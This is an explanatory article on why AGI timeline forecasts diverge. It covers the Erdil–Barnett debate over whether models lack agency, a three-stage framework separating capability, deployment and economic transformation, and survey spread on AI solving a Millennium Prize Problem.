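They disagreed mainly about agency, which here means the ability to carry out a plan, notice when it isn't working and change it. In a puzzle Erdil described, a password worth $3 is in one of ten files, and opening each file costs $1. Finding the password takes more than five tries on average, so a sensible person doesn't play. The language models of the time played and lost money, although they could solve hard mathematical problems. Erdil took this as a sign that they lacked something basic. He also argued that movement and everyday planning may be harder to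 reproduce than mathematics because they evolved over a far longer time.

Barnett had seen models get stuck in similar ways when using a web browser, but he expected developers to fix this within years. Games, language and mathematics had each looked difficult until somebody found a suitable method and applied enough compute. He thought that only one or two problems of that size might remain, and that large-scale training by trial and error could solve them.

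Erdil expected more obstacles, because solving one problem in AI has often revealed another. He also noted that the successes of the previous decade came while compute grew about a billionfold. If compute grew only a thousandfold more by 2030, that might be enough to solve one more large problem, but not necessarily the one that mattered most for the economy.

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to Barnett's view, since the games test planning, but Erdil could reply that the next obstacle will be work that lasts for months. Erdil had already moved toward Barnett's view before the debate. In 2023 he expected AI that could do any remote job in about 2064, but by 2025 he had moved that date to about 2055. He said he had underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics and how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

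### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues try to reduce the confusion by dividing the arrival of AGI into three stages. At the capability stage, a system with the necessary abilities exists, probably inside the company that built it. At the deployment stage, it is part of widely used products or everyday work. At the transformation stage, it has begun to have large, measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security.

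Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The survey questions are about capability, with a condition on price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require deployment, while Erdil and Barnett forecast economic transformation.

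The survey's date for the full automation of labour should not include time for deployment, because respondents were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment too, which would explain why the date is so late. Some respondents may also have mistakenly counted deployment.

The time between stages could be long or short. American factories began to use electricity two to four decades before it made manufacturing as a whole more productive. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but trying a chatbot takes much less effort than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Still, a sufficiently capable AI might help companies reorganize their work, which electricity could not do.

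Price affects how much time passes between the first two stages, capability and deployment. The imaginary AI that costs $10 billion a year would reach the capability stage on its first day but might not be deployed for decades. If an AI ran on one gaming card, deployment could begin almost immediately.

The definition of AGI can also affect what governments do. In wargames in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

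Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. Erdil and Barnett, for example, worked for the same employer and chose the same threshold, but their dates were about twenty years apart.

Forecasters can disagree just as much about a precisely defined event. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.
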